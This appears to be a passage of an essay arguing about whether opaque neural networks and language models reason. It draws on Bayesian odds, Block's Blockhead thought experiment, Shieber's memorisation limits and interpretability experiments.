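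The opposite inference is easier to find, at least in a careful form. In *The Chinese Room Problem With the 'LLMs only predict the next token'*, Miessler points out that a brain contains only neurons and their connections, just as a transformer contains only layers of weights, and describes both as "completely opaque". He concludes that we can find out whether something can reason only by giving it problems that require reasoning. His comparison shows that an opaque system can reason, but not that a given opaque system probably does.

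Climate models are opaque too. Doboszewski and Elder quote the philosopher Eric Winsberg, who observed that the people who build these models don't always fully understand why the models succeed or fail at simulating parts of the climate. This opacity is no reason to think that climate models reason, let alone that they are aware.

### Working out the odds

Bayes' theorem gives the effect of a piece of evidence $E$ on the probability of a hypothesis. Let $R$ mean that a network reasons reflectively. Then

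$$\frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(\text{not } R \mid E)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(E \mid \text{not } R)}.$$

Evidence changes the odds only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. The table uses invented figures and starts from a probability of 0.3 that the network reasons reflectively.

| Evidence | Probability if it does | Probability if it does not | New probability that it does |
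|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can explain the network | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| It passes a well-designed test | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| It fails that test | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| It passes a test that may be in its training data | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

For the second row, 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and 0.18 is 72 per cent of their sum, 0.25.

Opacity is about equally likely whether a network reasons or relies on thousands of local rules, because either kind would have billions of weights that nobody chose by hand and so would be hard to explain. A literal look-up table would be easy to explain, since anyone could point to the entry that held the answer. Opacity is therefore slight evidence that a network is not a table, but few sceptics believe that a network is literally a table.

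The calculation also shows that behaviour can be strong evidence about a system that nobody can explain, if a system without the ability would rarely pass the same test. Budding (2025) argues more modestly, in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, that opacity makes it difficult to evaluate what language models can do. This is correct, because people who don't know how a network works find it harder to estimate how often a system without the ability would pass, which is the 0.1 in the second row. If the true figure were 0.4, passing the test would only raise the probability that the system has the ability to 0.39.

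Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* describes how several prominent critics responded when GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on an American bar examination. They accepted the score but denied that it was evidence of legal reasoning. One can defend this for a particular examination, perhaps because the model had seen similar questions. But someone who says that no result could ever be evidence is assuming that every result is equally likely whether or not the system reasons. That assumption is false for reflection, because a system that finds its mistakes and changes its approach will do better on some problems than one that doesn't.

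### Confident claims about the algorithm

Opacity undercuts confident claims about the algorithm inside a network. Kelly argues in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that "pattern matching" describes the training task fairly well but gives almost no information about the algorithm. Anyone who claims that a network's inner workings are only pattern matching needs evidence from inside the network or from carefully chosen tests.

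Anyone who calls a network unknowable therefore cannot consistently be certain that it contains nothing but statistics, or that it contains a mind.

A sceptic can avoid this inconsistency by arguing from what people do know. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, start from the fact that models produce text by randomly sampling one token at a time, and examine why the result resembles abductive reasoning (inference to the best explanation). *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) proposes that models extrapolate from their training data in a direction set by the prompt. On this view, they do much more than parrot text but lack the advanced reasoning of people. Both are views about how models work, so evidence can count for or against them.

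Opacity means that nobody can deny with certainty, on the basis of the training objective alone, that networks reason. But someone who gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.3 thinks it is probably false, and can hold that opinion without knowing how the network works. One can also deny that a model has a particular ability after seeing it fail. If not knowing the mechanism were enough to rule out denial, nobody could deny that climate models reason either. Gilestro argues that people who reject all claims of intelligence in language models now need to give an argument, but he bases this on the accumulated evidence from behaviour and from inside networks, not on the lack of an explanation.

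Hill suggests that networks seem mysterious partly because we expect them to use our concepts. People look inside a network that recognises dogs and hope to find a unit for a wet nose or for fur, but there is no reason why it should divide up the world as we do. If Hill is right, opacity is partly a mismatch between a network's features and our concepts, and that mismatch has even less to do with whether the network reasons. However, researchers have also found some features that match familiar concepts, such as Texas.

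### A machine that looks everything up

Even perfect behaviour would not logically guarantee reasoning. The philosopher Ned Block supported this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) with an imaginary machine, now called Blockhead. Programmers record every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which the machine's side makes sense. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the user answers, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.

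The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He compares it to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but is copying each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. According to Millière and Buckner, most philosophers agree with him about Blockhead. The same reasoning applies to reflection, because a table could contain the student's proof, including the wrong middle term and its correction, and print it without checking anything.

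### Why the table cannot exist

A language model's version of this table would need an entry for every text that it might have to continue. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and contexts of only 20 tokens, the number of entries is

$$50{,}000^{20} = 5^{20} \times 10^{80} \approx 10^{94}.$$

The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms, and a model with a trillion parameters has only $10^{12}$ numbers in which to store anything.

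Most of those contexts are gibberish, so a table could leave them out. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) estimates that a word of English carries about 5 bits of information, so it is as unpredictable as a choice among 32 equally likely words. Twenty words then carry about 100 bits, so there are about $2^{100}$, or $10^{30}$, likely texts of that length. Block cites an estimate of the same size for the number of grammatical 20-word sentences. A model with a trillion parameters would still be too small to hold such a table by a factor of about $10^{18}$, and real models continue texts thousands of tokens long.

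Block anticipated this objection and calculated that an hour's conversation would need about $10^{1500}$ entries. He replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. That is a good reply about the definition, but it gives no reason to think an actual network might be such a machine.

Shieber calculated how long a memorising machine could sustain a conversation under the laws of physics. He assumed speech at 200 words a minute and one bit of storage in every Planck volume, which is far denser than any real memory. Each extra second of conversation multiplies the number of entries by about 100,000. The machine's size is also limited, because signals have to cross it before it can answer. Within these limits, it could sustain a conversation for at most about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius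 of one mile and a more realistic storage density could sustain one for less than six seconds. So although passing a test doesn't logically imply intelligence, Shieber argues that the test can reveal whether the extra conditions for intelligence hold.

Gilestro adds that language models are far smaller than their training data and so cannot be look-up tables. This rules out storing every text word for word, but a model could still store a great deal. Millière and Buckner report that models memorise some passages exactly, and that in one study neural networks learned random labels for millions of examples, where there was no rule to discover.

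AI models have proved VP ≠ VNP and a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, neither of which a human had proved before, so they can do more than look things up. These proofs refute an earlier claim by the commentator Arnaud Bertrand, quoted in Neuburger's *Do AI Models Think?* (2025), that AI can't solve a problem unless a human has already solved it.

### Shortcuts need very little space

The size argument rules out a table, which would need a separate entry for every case, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a single rule can cover countless cases. Block describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitates a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. One of its rules works for any sentence about the user's father, and the program may respond by asking what else comes to mind when they think of him. Block suggests that a machine with a modest set of recorded conversations and a collection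 of such tricks might do as well as most people in a long test, since people get bored and misread things.

A network can learn shortcuts its developers never intended. Budding describes an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses. All the pictures of horses in its training data carried a watermark, and the classifier was responding to the watermark. Its developers had not noticed because the test pictures came from the same collection.

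Millière and Buckner distinguish interpolation (handling cases similar to the training examples) from extrapolation (handling cases unlike them). A careful sceptic holds that language models interpolate well but extrapolate unreliably. For example, models capable of advanced mathematics have failed on variations of the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. A model that has learned to answer "they weigh the same" would get the original question right, but would also give this answer when comparing one kilogram of metal with two kilograms of feathers.

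High scores alone don't show whether a model reasons. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes reasoning models that won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad soon after Apple's researchers had called their thinking an illusion. A model could earn such scores with many narrow methods or a few general ones, and the difference would show mainly on unfamiliar problems.

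### How far the comparison with brains holds

Nobody can fully explain how a mathematician's brain finds an error in a proof, but that is no reason to doubt that mathematicians find errors. The computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff, quoted in Scientific American, calls human minds, animal minds and language models black boxes, and says that "psychology is well equipped to investigate black boxes". The comparison holds in this respect, because people can study how a system reasons before they can explain its parts.

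The comparison with people is weaker as an argument that networks reason. Each of us knows from experience what it is like to check a step, and other people have similar brains and learn in similar ways, so we are almost certain that they can reason before we test them. Networks don't have this similarity to us. The same exam result can also mean different things for a law student and a network, because the network may have been trained on most of the internet, perhaps including the questions.

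Insects are a better comparison because their brains are very unlike ours. Gilestro, who studies them, describes an experiment in which bumblebees learned to roll a ball to a target by watching another bee. When tested alone, the observers rolled the nearest ball, even though they had watched the other bee move one further away. This is good evidence that they had learned something about the task and weren't just copying a movement. The researchers could find this out without a wiring diagram of the bees' brains because they had chosen a test in which copying and flexible learning would lead to different behaviour.

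Some failures of language models are also weaker evidence against reasoning than they seem, because people fail in similar ways. Gilestro describes patients in whom surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. When researchers showed the word "walk" only to the right half, a patient got up and walked. The left half, which controls speech, had not seen the word, and the patient explained that he wanted a drink. Claude's claim that it had carried the 1 was similarly wrong, but an incorrect explanation doesn't show that no calculation took place. Millière and Buckner point out that people tend to accept an invalid argument if they already believe its conclusion, and that language models make the same kind of error.

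Researchers can record every activation in a neural network, run the same input a thousand times and change a single number to see what happens. They can't do this with a human brain, so the opacity of networks may be easier to reduce than the brain's.

### Trusting results without an explanation

People often need to know whether a model's answers are right rather than whether it reasons. Doboszewski and Elder discuss computational reliabilism, which Juan Durán and his co-authors developed. According to this view, researchers may believe an algorithm's results without understanding its inner workings if it is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

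Doboszewski and Elder accept this under certain conditions. The training data must cover a wide range of realistic possibilities, and researchers must keep track of biases their choices may introduce. Researchers should also test the method where they can already get the answer another way before using it on anything new.

In cosmology, researchers trained a neural network to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe from the properties of a single galaxy, and it was accurate to within about 10 per cent. But when they trained it on galaxies from one set of simulations, it couldn't make the estimate for galaxies from another. Because the network was opaque, they couldn't easily find out what it had learned from the first set.

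Test results have the same limitation. If a model gets 300 randomly chosen problems right, its error rate on problems of that kind is probably below 1 per cent, since a model with a higher rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. The calculation doesn't apply to other kinds of problem, where a shortcut that always worked on the first kind can fail.

Critics think trust requires more. The philosopher David Watson asks how we can be sure a model is right if we have no idea why it makes its predictions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that explanations produced afterwards show only how a black box might work, and that developers should often build models people can understand from the start. Doboszewski and Elder agree that there are good reasons to do so when a court uses an algorithm to estimate whether someone will reoffend, because that person may have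 a right to know the basis of the decision. American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (2025) also raises the concern that people can't repair technology they don't understand. But a partial explanation may be enough for a repair. For example, Anthropic's researchers traced Claude's unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training examples without explaining the rest of the network.

Even if the reliability view is correct, we can't use it to determine whether a network reasons, because a pocket calculator is reliable without reasoning and people reason despite making many mistakes.

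### Evidence that could decide the matter

Researchers who can't fully explain a network can still look for evidence that would be likely if the network reasons and unlikely if it uses a shortcut. Gilestro proposes that sceptics say in advance what would change their minds. Their criterion should describe a test that someone could run, and they should apply the same standard to people and animals. Those who believe that networks reason should also say which results would count against their view.

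One useful kind of test distinguishes between rules that give the same answers in ordinary cases. Budding imagines a network that tells cats from dogs. It might be using the ears or the shape of the pupils, and ordinary pictures may fit both rules. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils would test which rule it uses. Researchers can also control what a model learns from. Millière and Buckner describe models trained only on sentences in which the subject was next to the verb. The models still made the verb agree with its subject when many words came between them, so they had not just learned to match neighbouring words.

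Changing a network's internal state can provide evidence unavailable from its behaviour alone. Budding discusses an experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The edited model also wrote that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Changing one entry in a look-up table would change only one answer, so the wider effect suggests that several answers depended on a shared internal representation.

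The same approach can reveal general procedures. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer trained specifically on short programs, which learned to follow chains of assignments, such as finding the value of $c$ when $a = 7$, $b = a$ and $c = b$. Early in training it relied on shallow shortcuts. Later it developed a mechanism that passed values along the chain whatever variables and numbers the program contained, and interventions confirmed that it used this mechanism. In language models, researchers have found a general mechanism for simple logical arguments, but the models' knowledge of the world can override it when a conclusion is valid but false.

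Researchers could test for reflection by checking whether a model's correction changes with the mistake. They could also look for internal activity that differs between sound and unsound steps, and suppress it. If the model uses this activity to check its work, it should then make fewer corrections but continue correct proofs about as well as before.

Suppose a behavioural test has already raised the probability of reflective reasoning to 0.72, and that this intervention would work as predicted half the time if the model reasons reflectively and 5 per cent of the time if it doesn't. Success would raise the probability to 0.96. Failure would lower it only to 0.58, because the researchers might have suppressed the wrong activity.
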